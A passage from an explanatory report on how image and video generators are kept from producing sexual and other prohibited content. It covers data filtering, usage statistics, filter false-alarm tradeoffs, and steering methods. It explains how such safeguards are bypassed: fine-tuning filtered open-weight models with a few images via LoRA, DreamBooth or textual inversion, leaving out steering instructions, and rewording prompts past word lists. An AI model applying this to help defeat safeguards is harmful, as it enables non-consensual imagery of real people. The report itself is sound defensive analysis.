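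It does give figures for a side effect. The filter reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14% and of "man" by only 6%. Asked for a chief executive, the unfiltered GLIDE drew mostly men and the filtered one almost exclusively men. OpenAI suspected that the web images showed women in sexualised contexts more often, and that the classifiers might be biased too. It compensated by giving some of the remaining images more weight in training:

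weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

Another classifier estimates the probability that an image came from the unfiltered dataset rather than the filtered one. An image with a probability of 0.8 for "unfiltered" resembles those that the filter removed disproportionately, so it gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. With these weights, the frequencies of both words were within about 1% of their original values.

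Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 on a large scale to make sexual images of real people without their consent. Filtering the training data may be part of the reason. But OpenAI also checked prompts and generated images, blocked celebrities' names and suspended users, and nobody outside the company could run the model without those restrictions to see what it would draw.

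### Stable Diffusion, with a tighter and then a looser filter

Stability AI released the first version of Stable Diffusion with open weights in August 2022. The model's training images came from LAION and included a substantial amount of sexual content. The release came with an image filter, which anyone who downloaded the model could switch off.

Stability AI used LAION's classifier to remove adult content from the training data for version 2.0, released in November 2022, according to the company's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release*. The classifier estimates the probability that an image is unsafe. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2-base Model Card* gives the threshold as 0.1, so the filter removed even images that the classifier considered 85% likely to be harmless.

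Fortune (2022) reported that Emad Mostaque, the company's founder, told users it had to block the model from generating either children or pornography, one or the other, because allowing both was a recipe for disaster. Some users called this censorship. According to The Decoder, Mostaque replied that they could fine-tune the model on sexual images themselves.

Users also found version 2.0 worse at drawing celebrities and imitating particular artists. Mostaque attributed this to how the new version encoded text, and denied that the company had filtered out the artists. If he is right, replacing the text encoder can stop a model from following prompts that use a name, even though the pictures are still in the training data. Versions 1 and 2.0 would also differ in their encoder as well as their filter, which makes any comparison between them harder to interpret.

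The strict threshold removed many harmless pictures. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) says that the filter "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", so users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. For version 2.1 the company raised the threshold to 0.98, so the filter removed only pictures that the classifier rated almost certainly unsafe.

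Version 2.1 trained only briefly on the pictures that the looser filter let back in. Its model card, reproduced on Microsoft's *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1* page, lists 155,000 training steps with that filter. These followed about 1.7 million steps with the strict one. The looser filter was therefore used for about 8% of the training steps, a rough measure of its share of training because it ignores differences in image resolution and batch size.

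### A small difference in what the models drew

Brack, Friedrich and colleagues (2023) compared these versions in *Mitigating Inappropriateness in Image Generation*, a study of 11 models. They used about 4,700 prompts that users had written for image models and that were unusually likely to produce inappropriate pictures. Each model generated ten pictures per prompt. They counted a picture as inappropriate if either of two classifiers flagged it, one covering a wide range of content and the other only exposed genitalia.

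They also tested negative prompting and a method called SEGA. Both add a second text describing unwanted content and steer each step of generation away from it.

| Model | Filter for sexual content | Flagged, all prompts | Flagged, sexual prompts | Sexual prompts with negative prompting | Sexual prompts with SEGA |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | none | 38% | 29% | 9% | 5% |
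| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | none | 38% | 29% | 8% | 5% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | strict | 36% | 23% | 6% | 4% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | strict, then loose | 35% | 22% | 5% | 3% |
| MultiFusion | same image network as 1.4 | 31% | 22% | 2% | 1% |

The rate for sexual prompts was six points lower in version 2.0 than in 1.5, a reduction of about a fifth. Friedrich and colleagues later measured a similar relative reduction in their controlled experiment. But in a random set of 25 sexual prompts, the prompt with the most flagged pictures still had an average of 86% flagged with version 2.0, compared with 87% with version 1.5. Someone who tried a couple of dozen such prompts would therefore probably find one that worked about as well on the filtered model.

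The comparison may understate the filter's effect, because the broader classifier also flags some harmless pictures. For example, if a hypothetical 15 percentage points of each rate were false alarms, the true rate would have fallen from 14% to 8%, a reduction of more than 40%.

The lower rate attributed to the filter may also have another cause. MultiFusion combines the image network of version 1.4 with a more powerful text encoder, and its rate for sexual prompts was 22%, as low as that of version 2.1. A different encoder can apparently lower the rate as much as the filter seemed to, and version 2.0 also had a new encoder.

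Brack and colleagues conclude that instructions are more promising than filtering alone. SEGA reduced the rate for the unfiltered version 1.5 to 5%, compared with 23% for the filtered version 2.0 without instructions. They argue that instructions can steer a model away from inappropriate content if it has learned what such content looks like. They also point out that people disagree about what is inappropriate and that norms change. A developer can rewrite an instruction for each application, but changing a data filter means training the model again.

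The argument about flexibility is strong. The results give less support to the idea that a model needs to see inappropriate images to avoid them, since SEGA removed about 83% of the flagged pictures from both version 1.5 and version 2.0. But version 2.0 could evidently still draw such content, so these results don't establish how well instructions would work on a model that had learned almost nothing about it.

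Instructions have the same weakness as other kinds of steering, because anyone running an open-weight model can leave them out. Without them, version 1.5's rate returns to 29%, while version 2.0's stays at 23%. Stability AI promoted negative prompts as a feature for users, who could choose what to put in them. On a hosted model, data filtering and instructions work together, and version 2.1 with SEGA had the lowest rate of the four Stable Diffusion versions.

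### A much larger difference in what people made

To see how people used these models, Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai for pictures using three general terms for sexual content. The searches returned at least 179,345 results for Stable Diffusion 1, 128 for version 2 and at least 300,000 for SDXL, which Stability AI released in July 2023. Among the fine-tuned models that other people had shared, they counted 37,075 sexual ones based on version 1, 186 based on version 2 and 19,015 based on SDXL.

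The researchers see a strong association between filtering and reduced sexual use, but acknowledge that other factors may contribute. Judging by their numbers, general popularity was one of the largest. For every ordinary fine-tuned model there were 0.49 sexual ones based on version 1 and 0.20 based on version 2, which implies about 76,000 ordinary models for version 1 and 930 for version 2. People therefore made about 80 times fewer ordinary models from version 2 as well, and the shift towards ordinary content accounts for only a further factor of about 2.5 in the drop in sexual models.

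However, popularity partly depends on filtering. One Reddit user wrote that people had abandoned version 2.0 because it couldn't generate sexual content. The filter also made the model worse at drawing people in general, which would have put off many other users. But some may have left because the new text encoder made their old prompts less effective, and the figures don't show how many left for each reason.

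SDXL adds less evidence than it seems to. Kamachee and colleagues infer, largely from how people used the model, that Stability AI went back to training on sexual content. The SDXL report doesn't describe how the company handled such images. Because the inference relies on usage figures, those figures can't also be independent evidence of what filtering does. SDXL was also newer and more capable, which would have attracted users whatever its training data contained.

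Users' preference for the better model may explain why search results differed a thousandfold when flagged pictures fell by only a fifth. A classifier can flag a crude picture as readily as a convincing one, but people who want a convincing picture will choose the model that draws it best. If version 1 was free to download and even somewhat better at sexual content, most of these people had little reason to use version 2.

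### Which video models people use

In October 2025, for the main part of the study, Kamachee and colleagues selected ten frequently downloaded families of open-weight video models. They counted search results for each family on Reddit, Civitai and a site that archives Civitai's models. The table covers six of the ten families and gives each one's share of ordinary results, followed by its share of sexual ones.

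| Model family | Reddit search results | Models on Civitai and the archive | Videos on Civitai |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wan 2.x (Alibaba) | 15.8% / 40.1% | 41.2% / 62.0% | 90.6% / 94.1% |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 24.0% / 45.5% | 8.8% / 7.8% | no data |
| HunyuanVideo | 8.7% / 6.0% | 23.7% / 15.9% | 3.3% / 4.9% |
| LTX-Video | 10.9% / 0.5% | 2.5% / 5.9% | 6.1% / 1.0% |
| CogVideoX | 7.9% / 0.6% | 0.8% / 0.7% | 0.04% / 0.02% |
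| Mochi 1 | 4.4% / 0.2% | 13.6% / 0.7% | no data |

Wan accounts for 94.1% of the sexual videos on Civitai and 90.6% of the ordinary ones, so most of its lead in sexual videos reflects its overall popularity there. The Reddit results and the fine-tuned models give better evidence that people favour Wan for sexual content in particular.

The researchers also name Stable Video Diffusion, HunyuanVideo and LTX-Video as disproportionately used for sexual content, but the evidence for these is mixed. HunyuanVideo and LTX-Video each account for a larger share of sexual results than of ordinary ones on only one of the three measures. Stable Video Diffusion does so on Reddit but not among the models on Civitai. The researchers also count sexual content in general as a stand-in for sexual videos of real people made without their consent, because searching for those videos would be unethical and legally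 risky.

These shares are hard to connect with filtering because the developers disclosed so little about it. Alibaba's technical report for Wan 2.1 has one sentence on filtering, which mentions scoring all the training data for sexual or otherwise inappropriate content. The developers of CogVideoX told the researchers by email that they had filtered their data, but gave no details. The reports on the other eight families don't mention filtering for sexual content. Mochi 1 is one of those eight, and people rarely used it for such content, whereas Wan's developer did report a filter. Whether a developer reported filtering is therefore a poor guide to how people used its model. Kamachee and colleagues conclude that Wan's filter doesn't seem to have been a strong safeguard, but nobody outside Alibaba can tell how strict it was or what people would have made with an unfiltered version.

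Keeping the weights private doesn't guarantee less misuse either, because the developer still has to restrict what users can make. In a comparison on Reddit, xAI's closed model Grok Imagine, which the company allows to produce sexual videos, accounted for 12.7% of the sexual results. In late December 2025, after the researchers had collected their data, people began using Grok's image editing to make sexual pictures of others without their consent. Grok produced up to 7,751 sexualised images an hour.

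### Why an imperfect filter might still help

Kamachee and colleagues argue that filtering a new model is still useful when unfiltered models are already available. They call the opposing view the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument. To misuse a filtered model, someone has to fine-tune it first, which takes skill, data and time. They point out that many people who make sexual images of others without consent are minors with little technical skill, so even small obstacles may stop some of them.

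They compare this with online piracy, where determined people can always find a copy. One analysis they cite concluded that removing links to pirated material from search results increased legal sales by 11 to 14%. This supports the general idea that inconvenience changes behaviour, but it concerns access to finished files and is little evidence of how much inconvenience a data filter creates.

The weak point in the argument is that only one person has to do the extra work of fine-tuning a filtered model. Once they share the result, everyone else can download it. Civitai reported that its users trained 446,000 small add-ons for models on its site in 2024. Kamachee and colleagues therefore want the platforms that distribute such models to act as well, but their own example shows that this also has limits. After Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, users copied more than 5,000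 of these models to Hugging Face, another platform.

Filtering seems most useful when the new model is better than those already available, because otherwise people who want sexual content will keep using an older model. If the new model is much better, they have a reason to switch, and the filter can delay them or reduce the quality of the sexual content they generate.

The effect also depends on how much a filter misses. Koltermann (2026), in *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, reports that detectors missed some images of children in training data and that removing the ones they found gave only limited protection.

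### What developers disclose now

Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [dev]* model card gives one of the fuller accounts of a developer's safeguards. It says the company filtered several categories of sexual content from the pretraining data, worked with the Internet Watch Foundation to remove known child sexual abuse material, and then fine-tuned the model to suppress certain concepts. The licence requires anyone who runs the model to use filters or review the output manually.

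Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) also reports tests by an outside company, Cinder, which used about 3,800 prompts to test whether models would make sexual images of children, or of real people without their consent. The five FLUX.2 models failed less than a tenth as often as other popular open-weight models, including some from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The paper gives the failure rates relative to the worst model, so the absolute rates are unclear. Cinder did not test the models after further fine-tuning by users.

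The tests suggest that data filtering alone left many failures that further training could prevent. Fine-tuning for safety reduced failures by 77 to 98% compared with earlier versions of the same models, even though the company had already filtered the pretraining data for those versions. Measuring how much the filter itself helped would require testing a model trained on unfiltered data.

OpenAI now gives less detail about filtering than it did in 2022. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* still said that OpenAI had tried to remove graphic sexual and violent content and some hate symbols. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, says in its account of the training data that the company uses safety classifiers "to help prevent or reduce the use of harmful or sensitive content". That wording doesn't specify how much OpenAI removed or which categories it covered.

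European law requires companies to publish a summary of the data used to train general-purpose AI models, and regulators have been able to enforce this since August 2026. In the official *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models*, companies describe in general terms how they removed illegal content, but they don't have to give specific details of their internal practices. Black Forest Labs' summary for its newer model, FLUX 3, reports more than a billion training images and describes the image datasets as "safety-filtered", but doesn't give a threshold or the number of images removed.

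Researchers at the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin collect and grade these summaries. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* gives FLUX 3 a B for transparency and a C for usefulness. OpenAI's GPT Images 2.0 gets a C+ and a D+, and Midjourney's models get a D and a D+. The researchers found summaries for some Google models but could not find any for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, Imagen 4 Fast or Veo 3.1. A missing summary doesn't show that Google failed to filter its data. Alibaba's Qwen-Image is on none of their lists.

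*MONET* (2026), an open dataset for training image models, documents each step of its safety filtering. The first step removed 1.29 million images that LAION had dropped from a safer edition of its own collection. Three classifiers then checked the rest, and any image flagged by at least one was removed, which took out another 1.19 million. The two steps removed 2.1% of the pool and left 118.6 million images. A final check inspected the 100 remaining images most similar to a few known unsafe pictures and found nothing more to remove. Because the dataset is public, other researchers can repeat the check with different classifiers, or train a model on the dataset and test what it can still draw.

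## Teaching a missing concept with a few images

Anyone who can download a filtered model can also fine-tune it on pictures of whatever the filter removed. Because this takes work and example images, it makes sense only when an ordinary prompt fails. *Diffusion-Based Data Augmentation for Image Recognition* (2026) gives typical cases for Stable Diffusion, which can draw an airplane or a cat without further training but often fails on a sage thrasher (a songbird) or a lymphocyte (a white blood cell). How much training a missing concept needs depends largely on how much of it the model can already draw.

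### Three ways to add a concept

Textual inversion teaches the model a new word and leaves its weights alone. Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022), in *An Image is Worth One Word*, started with three to five pictures of something specific, such as a particular teapot. They added an invented word, S*, to the text encoder's vocabulary and ran ordinary training steps with captions like "A photo of S*", but adjusted only the vector v that stands for the new word:

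v* = the v that minimises E ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t, c(v))‖²

This is the same squared error as in pretraining. Users can then put S* in any prompt, for example to ask for an oil painting of the teapot. The new word captured details such as colour patterns better than people's written descriptions did, but the method struggled with precise shapes.

DreamBooth trains the weights themselves. Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2022), in *DreamBooth*, also used three to five pictures and captioned each one "a [V] dog", where [V] is a rare token with little meaning of its own. The word "dog" lets the model use what it knows about dogs in general to draw this one in new poses. Such narrow training can make a model forget what other dogs look like, so the researchers mixed in pictures of ordinary dogs that the original model had generated:

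L = error on "a [V] dog" + λ · error on "a dog"

Here λ weights the second term. People who compared the two methods on Stable Diffusion found DreamBooth more faithful to the subject 68% of the time and textual inversion 22%. Ruiz and colleagues point out that textual inversion can express only what the frozen model can draw.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, developed it for language models. If W is a weight matrix with d rows and k columns, the adapted layer uses

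W + BA

where B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. B starts at zero, so at first the model behaves exactly as before. The rank r is small, which limits how many independent ways the addition can change the layer's output but saves a great deal of memory. For example, a matrix in the language model GPT-3 with 12,288 rows and 12,288 columns has 150,994,944 weights. With r = 4, B and A together have 4 × (12,288 + 12,288) = 98,304, or one for every 1,536 in the original. For the whole of GPT-3, this reduced the file that a user has to store for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

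People often combine the last two methods, using DreamBooth's captions and training only LoRA's matrices. *Few-shot multi-token DreamBooth with LoRa for style-consistent character generation* (2025) describes LoRA as the most widely adopted way to fine-tune models like Stable Diffusion. *Diffu-LoRA* (2026) still follows DreamBooth's set-up.

A single picture can be enough to teach a model a subject of a familiar kind. *T-LoRA* (2025) compares fine-tuning SDXL on one, two and three pictures. With ordinary LoRA, similarity to the subject stayed at 0.90 throughout, while agreement with the prompt rose from 0.232 to 0.251. The extra pictures apparently helped the model put the subject in new settings but did not make it more recognisable. T-LoRA, a variant designed to prevent overfitting, reached a prompt agreement of 0.256 with one picture.

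### What a new word shows about the model

Textual inversion learns a new word vector without changing the denoiser, so if the vector brings out a concept, the denoiser could already draw that concept, or something close to it, given the right input. The vector is also too small to store the example pictures in any detail. In Stable Diffusion 1.4 it has 768 numbers, while a colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432. Most of what appears in the output therefore has to come from the weights, which makes textual inversion a useful test of whether a censored model can still draw a concept.

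The qualification "something close to it" matters because a model trained without images of a particular teapot may still have learned enough about spouts, handles and glazes to draw it. The test also becomes less informative when the search can adjust more numbers. *Medical diffusion on a budget* (2023) used larger vectors and more examples to extend textual inversion to several kinds of medical image. Some of the information in such results may come from the examples, as with the search for better starting noise by Samuel and colleagues.

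A failed search is weaker evidence than a successful one, because a search that fails with one setting might succeed with another. Gal and colleagues found that some concepts came out better with fewer steps or a higher learning rate.

### A model trained without paintings

In *Opt-In Art*, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model needs to see art in pretraining before it can learn a painter's style. From a large collection of photographs with machine-written captions, they removed images whose captions contained words such as "painting", "sketch" or "cubism", then images that CLIP rated as too similar to such terms. They trained a denoiser from scratch on the remaining 9.11 million photographs. Their text encoder was BERT, a language model trained only on text. It may have learned that Monet was a painter, but it had never processed a picture of his work.

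Some art got through the filter. One of the researchers found art in 71 of 10,000 random images from the filtered set, mostly sculptures, logos and installations. At that rate, the full set would contain about 65,000 such images. None of the 71 was a painting, but a sample of this size can't rule out as many as 2,700 paintings in the full set. Verma and colleagues found that a single artist's style became recognisable at about 100 to 250 images. Any leftover paintings would probably be by many different artists, though, and their captions wouldn't contain the filtered words.

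The researchers also used textual inversion to check what the model had learned. A new word trained on a set of Van Gogh's paintings brought out his style in Stable Diffusion 1.4 but not in the photograph-only model. They report this for only one artist and show example pictures, not scores.

They then trained a separate LoRA adapter for each of 17 artists, using 9 to 50 paintings per artist. Each caption described what the painting showed and ended with "in the style of V* art". The loss had two parts:

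L = ‖ε̂_new(xₜ, C*) − ε‖² + 50 · ‖ε̂_new(xₜ, C) − ε̂_old(xₜ, C)‖²

C* is the caption with the style phrase, and C is the caption without it. "Old" and "new" refer to the model before and after adaptation. The first part teaches the style. The second penalises the model for changing how it responds to prompts without the phrase, which ties the style to those words. In a test of turning photographs into paintings, the average style score was 0.29 with the second part and 0.14 without it. A rank-1 adapter, the smallest possible, scored 0.29, and a rank-64 adapter scored 0.21.

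In the main test, the models generated new pictures from text. A higher style score means a picture's style matches the artist's paintings more closely.

| Model | How it got the style | Style score |
|---|---|---:|
| Photograph-only | LoRA adapter | 0.34 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | artist's name in the prompt | 0.22 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | StyleAligned | 0.47 |
| Photograph-only | StyleAligned | 0.22 |

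StyleAligned copies the style of a reference picture during generation, without training. It scored less than half as high on the photograph-only model, presumably because it relies on knowledge of art already in the weights.

In a user study, 76.2% of participants preferred the adapted photograph-only model to Stable Diffusion 1.4 prompted with the artist's name. This comparison gave the adapted model an advantage, because its adapter had trained on paintings chosen for consistent colours and brushwork, while the artist's name covers a whole career. When Stable Diffusion was used with StyleAligned, people chose the photograph-only model 31.5% of the time, so pretraining on art still helped.

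Seeing art in pretraining was less of an advantage for fine-tuning. Ren and colleagues estimate that more than 191 million of Stable Diffusion 1.4's training images contained art. Yet when they added an adapter to both models and used them to turn photographs into paintings, people liked the results about equally.

The researchers also trained an adapter on 11 works by the painter Alan Kenny, with his permission. He found the compositions of the generated images weak but said that people who knew his work would think the images were his.

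Filtering therefore left the model unable to imitate an artist's style without further training, but an average of 22 paintings per artist was enough to teach it one. Ren and colleagues conclude that restricting training data may not be enough to protect artists' styles. The filter gives more protection on a hosted service that doesn't let users train the model. Even with open weights, a user needs suitable examples. Paintings are easy to find, but possessing examples of some prohibited material is a crime.

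### Is style a fair test?

A painter's style may be unusually easy to add, because much of what a painting shows, such as a street, also appears in photographs. Ren and colleagues used an approximate method to estimate which training images had most influenced some of their generated pictures. The top five for a picture in Picasso's style were all paintings, but the most influential images for the examples in the styles of Matisse and Lichtenstein were ordinary photographs.

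Varied pretraining data probably helped too. The photograph-only model had seen millions of different scenes, unlike the toy model that Okawa and colleagues could not correct by fine-tuning.

Concepts with a structure unlike anything in the training data could be harder to teach, because they have no good category to start from. DreamBooth depends on a familiar category such as "dog", and Ruiz and colleagues found that training was slower and the results worse when the category was wrong or missing.

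Chest X-rays provide a harmless test. Chambon, Bluethgen and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting Pretrained Vision-Language Foundational Models to Medical Imaging Domains*, tried to teach Stable Diffusion 1.4 to draw pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, using five X-rays that showed it and five normal ones. They then generated 50 pictures with the condition in the prompt and 50 without, and ran them through a classifier trained on real X-rays. The score is the probability that the classifier rates a random picture from the first group as more likely to show effusion than a random one from the second, so 0.5 is chance.

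The original model scored 0.51. It could draw black-and-white pictures of a chest, but the words "pleural effusion" had no useful effect. Textual inversion raised the score to 0.74, although the classifier found the condition in only 24% of the pictures meant to show it. Training the denoiser with a safeguard against forgetting raised the score to 0.98. Without the safeguard, the score was 0.46. So ten pictures were enough to teach the model one unfamiliar medical finding, but the generated X-rays lacked variety.

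Learning several findings took far more data. In *RoentGen* (2022), Chambon, Bluethgen and colleagues tested five conditions, including collapsed lungs and enlarged hearts. Images from a DreamBooth model trained on a few examples had an average classification score of 0.61. A model fine-tuned for 1,000 steps on 38,009 X-rays paired with radiologists' reports averaged 0.82 to 0.84, depending on the learning rate. Real X-rays averaged about 0.82. These similar scores don't show that the generated images were as good as real ones, because the researchers suspect that the fine-tuned model exaggerated each condition, which made it easier to classify. Judging by eye, they preferred a model trained for 60,000 steps, which scored 0.81.

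They also replaced the pretrained denoiser with a randomly initialized one. After 1,000 steps at the same learning rate, the new denoiser scored 0.74 and the pretrained one 0.82, but after 60,000 steps they were about equal. Knowledge of ordinary pictures made learning faster without clearly improving the final score. A filtered model has the same kind of head start, since its training data still cover most ordinary subjects.

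The X-ray results suggest that a model can learn to draw a crude, repetitive version of an unfamiliar concept from a few images, but needs thousands to draw it reliably in many forms. Chest X-rays weren't wholly new to Stable Diffusion, so a concept unlike anything in the training data might need more.

### How much training it takes

The training behind these results was short compared with pretraining.

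| Added concept | Method | Example images | Training |
|---|---|---:|---|
| A particular object | textual inversion | 3 to 5 | 5,000 steps, about two hours on two graphics processors |
| A particular object or pet | DreamBooth | 3 to 5 | about 1,000 steps, five minutes on one processor |
| A painter's style | LoRA, photograph-only model | 9 to 50 | 1,000 steps with 5 pictures each |
| One X-ray finding | training the denoiser | 10 | 400 steps, 15 minutes on one processor |
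| Several X-ray findings | training the denoiser and text encoder | 38,009 | 1,000 steps with 256 pictures each, about 20 minutes on many processors |

Broader additions take more compute. *Fanar 2.0* (2026), which presents a set of Arabic AI models, fine-tuned a version of FLUX.1 to improve its cultural coverage. The training ran for 200,000 steps with 4 pictures each, which is 160 times as many pictures, counting repeats, as one of Ren and colleagues' adapters processed. The project also tried more than 60 training configurations to find good settings, which took compute beyond that of the final run.

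Researchers have recently restored erased concepts, sometimes with few images, such as the 50 used for a golf ball in *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026). Restoring an erased concept may be easier than teaching a model one it never learned, because traces of the erased concept can remain in the weights.

Language models provide more direct evidence of how well filtering resists relearning. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that models trained without text about biological threats resisted up to 10,000 steps, or 300 million tokens, of fine-tuning on such text. The photograph-only model was far less resistant to fine-tuning on paintings. This may be because a painter's style appears in every example, while technical knowledge consists of many separate facts. If so, a forbidden concept with a consistent appearance will be easier to restore than one that takes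 many forms.

Kamachee and colleagues found few earlier tests of open-weight models under harmful fine-tuning. To measure how much a filter delays relearning, researchers could fine-tune filtered and unfiltered versions of the same image model on increasing numbers of pictures of the removed concept. They would also need to fine-tune control versions on unrelated safe pictures, because Friedrich and colleagues found that such training can by itself raise the rate of unsafe outputs.

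## Filters on prompts and images

Prompt filters, image filters and steering leave a trained model's weights unchanged, so the model can still respond to many wordings of a forbidden request. A filter has to catch all of them without blocking harmless requests.

### Lists of forbidden words

The simplest prompt filter looks for words on a list. Suppose a service forbids pictures of cats on skateboards and its filter blocks every prompt that contains both "cat" and "skateboard". The filter would let through "a kitten riding a plank on wheels" and block "a cat asleep beside a skateboard".

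The Chinese technology company Baidu released a demo of its image model ERNIE-ViLG in August 2022. The next month, MIT Technology Review's *There’s no Tiananmen Square in the new Chinese image-making AI* reported that the demo rejected the names of Chinese leaders and Baidu's chief executive, as well as the word "revolution". It accepted "democracy" and "government" but rejected "democracy Middle East" and "British government". A block on "revolution" would presumably also prevent users from generating pictures of the Industrial Revolution.

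Baidu's ERNIE-ViLG demo wouldn't show Tiananmen Square either. If the filter rejected the request before the model drew anything, we can't tell from this whether the model had learned what the square looks like. Baidu had not published an explanation of its rules and declined to comment. The error message at first mentioned sensitive words, but by 12 September it said only that the request didn't meet the relevant rules.

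Word lists also miss requests that contain nothing suspicious. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) collected the 4,703 user-written prompts that Brack and colleagues later used to compare 11 models. A text classifier rated only 1.5% of the prompts as toxic, yet image classifiers flagged 39% of the pictures that Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated from them. Toxicity isn't the same as nudity or gore, so a list aimed at those subjects might have caught more. But some prompts contain almost nothing that a list could block without forbidding ordinary words like "Japanese". In another test, the researchers used ambiguous prompts that differed only in the country they named. On average, 35% of the pictures showed nudity, and for Japan more than 75% did.

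### Similarity to forbidden requests

A more flexible filter compares meanings. It turns the prompt into a vector with a text encoder and measures how close that vector is to those of known forbidden requests. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Disciplined Diffusion*, describe this as the common design. If f is the encoder, P the stored set of forbidden requests and τ a threshold, the filter blocks a prompt p when

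max over p* in P of cos(f(p), f(p*)) > τ

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

In an invented example with two-entry vectors, the stored request, "a cat on a skateboard", has the vector (1, 0). The request for a kitten on a plank has (0.8, 0.6), which gives a cosine of 0.80 with the stored request. The request for a cat asleep beside a skateboard has (0.9, 0.44), which gives 0.90. A threshold of 0.75 blocks both requests, and a threshold of 0.85 blocks only the sleeping cat, which is the innocent request. No threshold can block the kitten and allow the sleeping cat, because the sleeping cat has the higher cosine.

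Real encoders use hundreds of numbers and separate many prompts better than this. They still place some innocent prompts close to forbidden ones, particularly when the two share most of their words.

### False alarms when few requests are forbidden

Most people who use an image generator want something harmless, so a filter that wrongly blocks even a small share of innocent requests can block more of them than forbidden ones. Suppose a service receives a million requests and 1% of them, or 10,000, are for something forbidden. The table uses invented numbers to show three settings of an imaginary filter.

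| Setting | Forbidden requests caught | Innocent requests blocked | Forbidden requests missed | Innocent people refused | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Loose | 70% | 0.5% | 3,000 | 4,950 | 59% |
| Medium | 90% | 5% | 1,000 | 49,500 | 15% |
| Strict | 98% | 20% | 200 | 198,000 | 5% |

The last column follows from

correct share = b · r / (b · r + (1 − b) · f)

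where b is the share of requests that are forbidden, r the share of those that the filter catches, and f the share of innocent requests that it blocks. Moving from the medium to the strict setting stops 800 more forbidden requests and 148,500 more innocent ones, or about 186 innocent requests for each forbidden one. Whether that is acceptable depends on the harm. A developer might accept it for sexual images of children but not for pictures of people smoking.

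Adding a second filter can block fewer innocent requests than tightening the first. Suppose an image filter follows the medium prompt filter, and it misses 20% of forbidden pictures and withholds 2% of innocent ones. If the two filters make mistakes independently, 200 forbidden requests get through, as with the strict setting, but the service refuses about 68,000 innocent requests instead of 198,000. In practice, a borderline request often leads to a borderline picture, so the gain would probably be smaller.

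### Classifiers that check the picture

An image filter checks the finished picture, regardless of how the user worded the prompt. It can therefore catch unsafe pictures that come from harmless prompts, but only if its developer built it to detect that kind of content.

Stable Diffusion's original checker replaced flagged pictures with black ones. *Evaluating a Synthetic Image Dataset Generated with Stable Diffusion* (Stöckl, 2022) used version 1.4 to generate ten pictures from the dictionary definition of each of 26,204 nouns. The checker blacked out 4,620 of the 262,040 pictures, or 1.76%. Some of these were clearly mistakes, such as pictures for "system clock". Others may have been correct, because the dictionary includes vulgar terms. Stöckl didn't separate the two, so false alarms made up at most 1.76% of the pictures in this test.

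Stöckl found that the checker also let through some sexual pictures, and cites an earlier analysis that found it ignored violence and gore. A filter that covers only one subject can more easily keep its rate of false alarms low.

Zhang and colleagues cite a false-alarm rate of up to 99% for safety filters and nudity detectors. That rate can't apply to ordinary requests to Stable Diffusion if its checker blacked out so few pictures of dictionary terms. Presumably the higher figure comes from innocent pictures that look much more like forbidden ones, such as people with a lot of bare skin. A false-alarm rate is hard to interpret without a description of the innocent pictures used to measure it.

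Newer models can write legible words inside a picture, which these classifiers weren't designed to handle. In *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words*, Kumar, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025) had five models draw pictures containing offensive words and tested three ways to detect them. The first two, a detector of unsafe scenes and Stable Diffusion's checker, classify the picture as a whole. The third reads the words in the picture and passes them to a classifier for toxic text.

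| Image model | Unsafe-scene detector | Stable Diffusion checker | Text reader and toxicity classifier |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| FLUX | 16.2% | 46.5% | 90.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 14.0% | 33.2% | 76.4% |
| Infinity | 9.7% | 31.2% | 64.8% |
| DeepFloyd IF | 6.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |
| SDXL | 6.6% | 27.5% | 49.7% |

The toxicity classifier detected all of these words in the prompts. It missed many of them in the images because of small spelling errors, even where a person could still recognise the word. This probably explains why detection worked best on FLUX, which spells most accurately. Some of the words it missed in SDXL's images may be too garbled to offend anyone.

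Checking the prompt isn't enough either, because some phrases are offensive only in context. Kumar and colleagues give the example of "yellow fever", which refers to a disease when it appears with a picture of a hospital but can be a sexual remark when it appears with a picture of people of a particular ethnicity. A filter would need to check both the words and the picture to distinguish the two meanings.

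### Steering with the model's own knowledge

Safe Latent Diffusion, the method that Schramowski and colleagues developed, uses no separate classifier. To the two noise estimates that ordinary guidance combines, one without text and one with the user's prompt c, it adds a third, made with a text s that lists 20 kinds of unwanted content, such as violence, nudity and weapons. At each step the system computes

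ε̄ = ε̂(xₜ) + g · [ε̂(xₜ, c) − ε̂(xₜ) − γ]

γ = μ · [ε̂(xₜ, s) − ε̂(xₜ)]

Here g is the strength of ordinary guidance, equal to 1 + w in the earlier formula. The term γ points towards the unwanted content, so subtracting it pushes the picture away. The factor μ limits the correction to the entries where the prompt seems to be leading towards that content:

μ = min(1, k · |ε̂(xₜ, c) − ε̂(xₜ, s)|) if ε̂(xₜ, c) − ε̂(xₜ, s) < λ, and 0 otherwise

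The published formula has "max" in place of "min", but the accompanying text describes a cap at 1.

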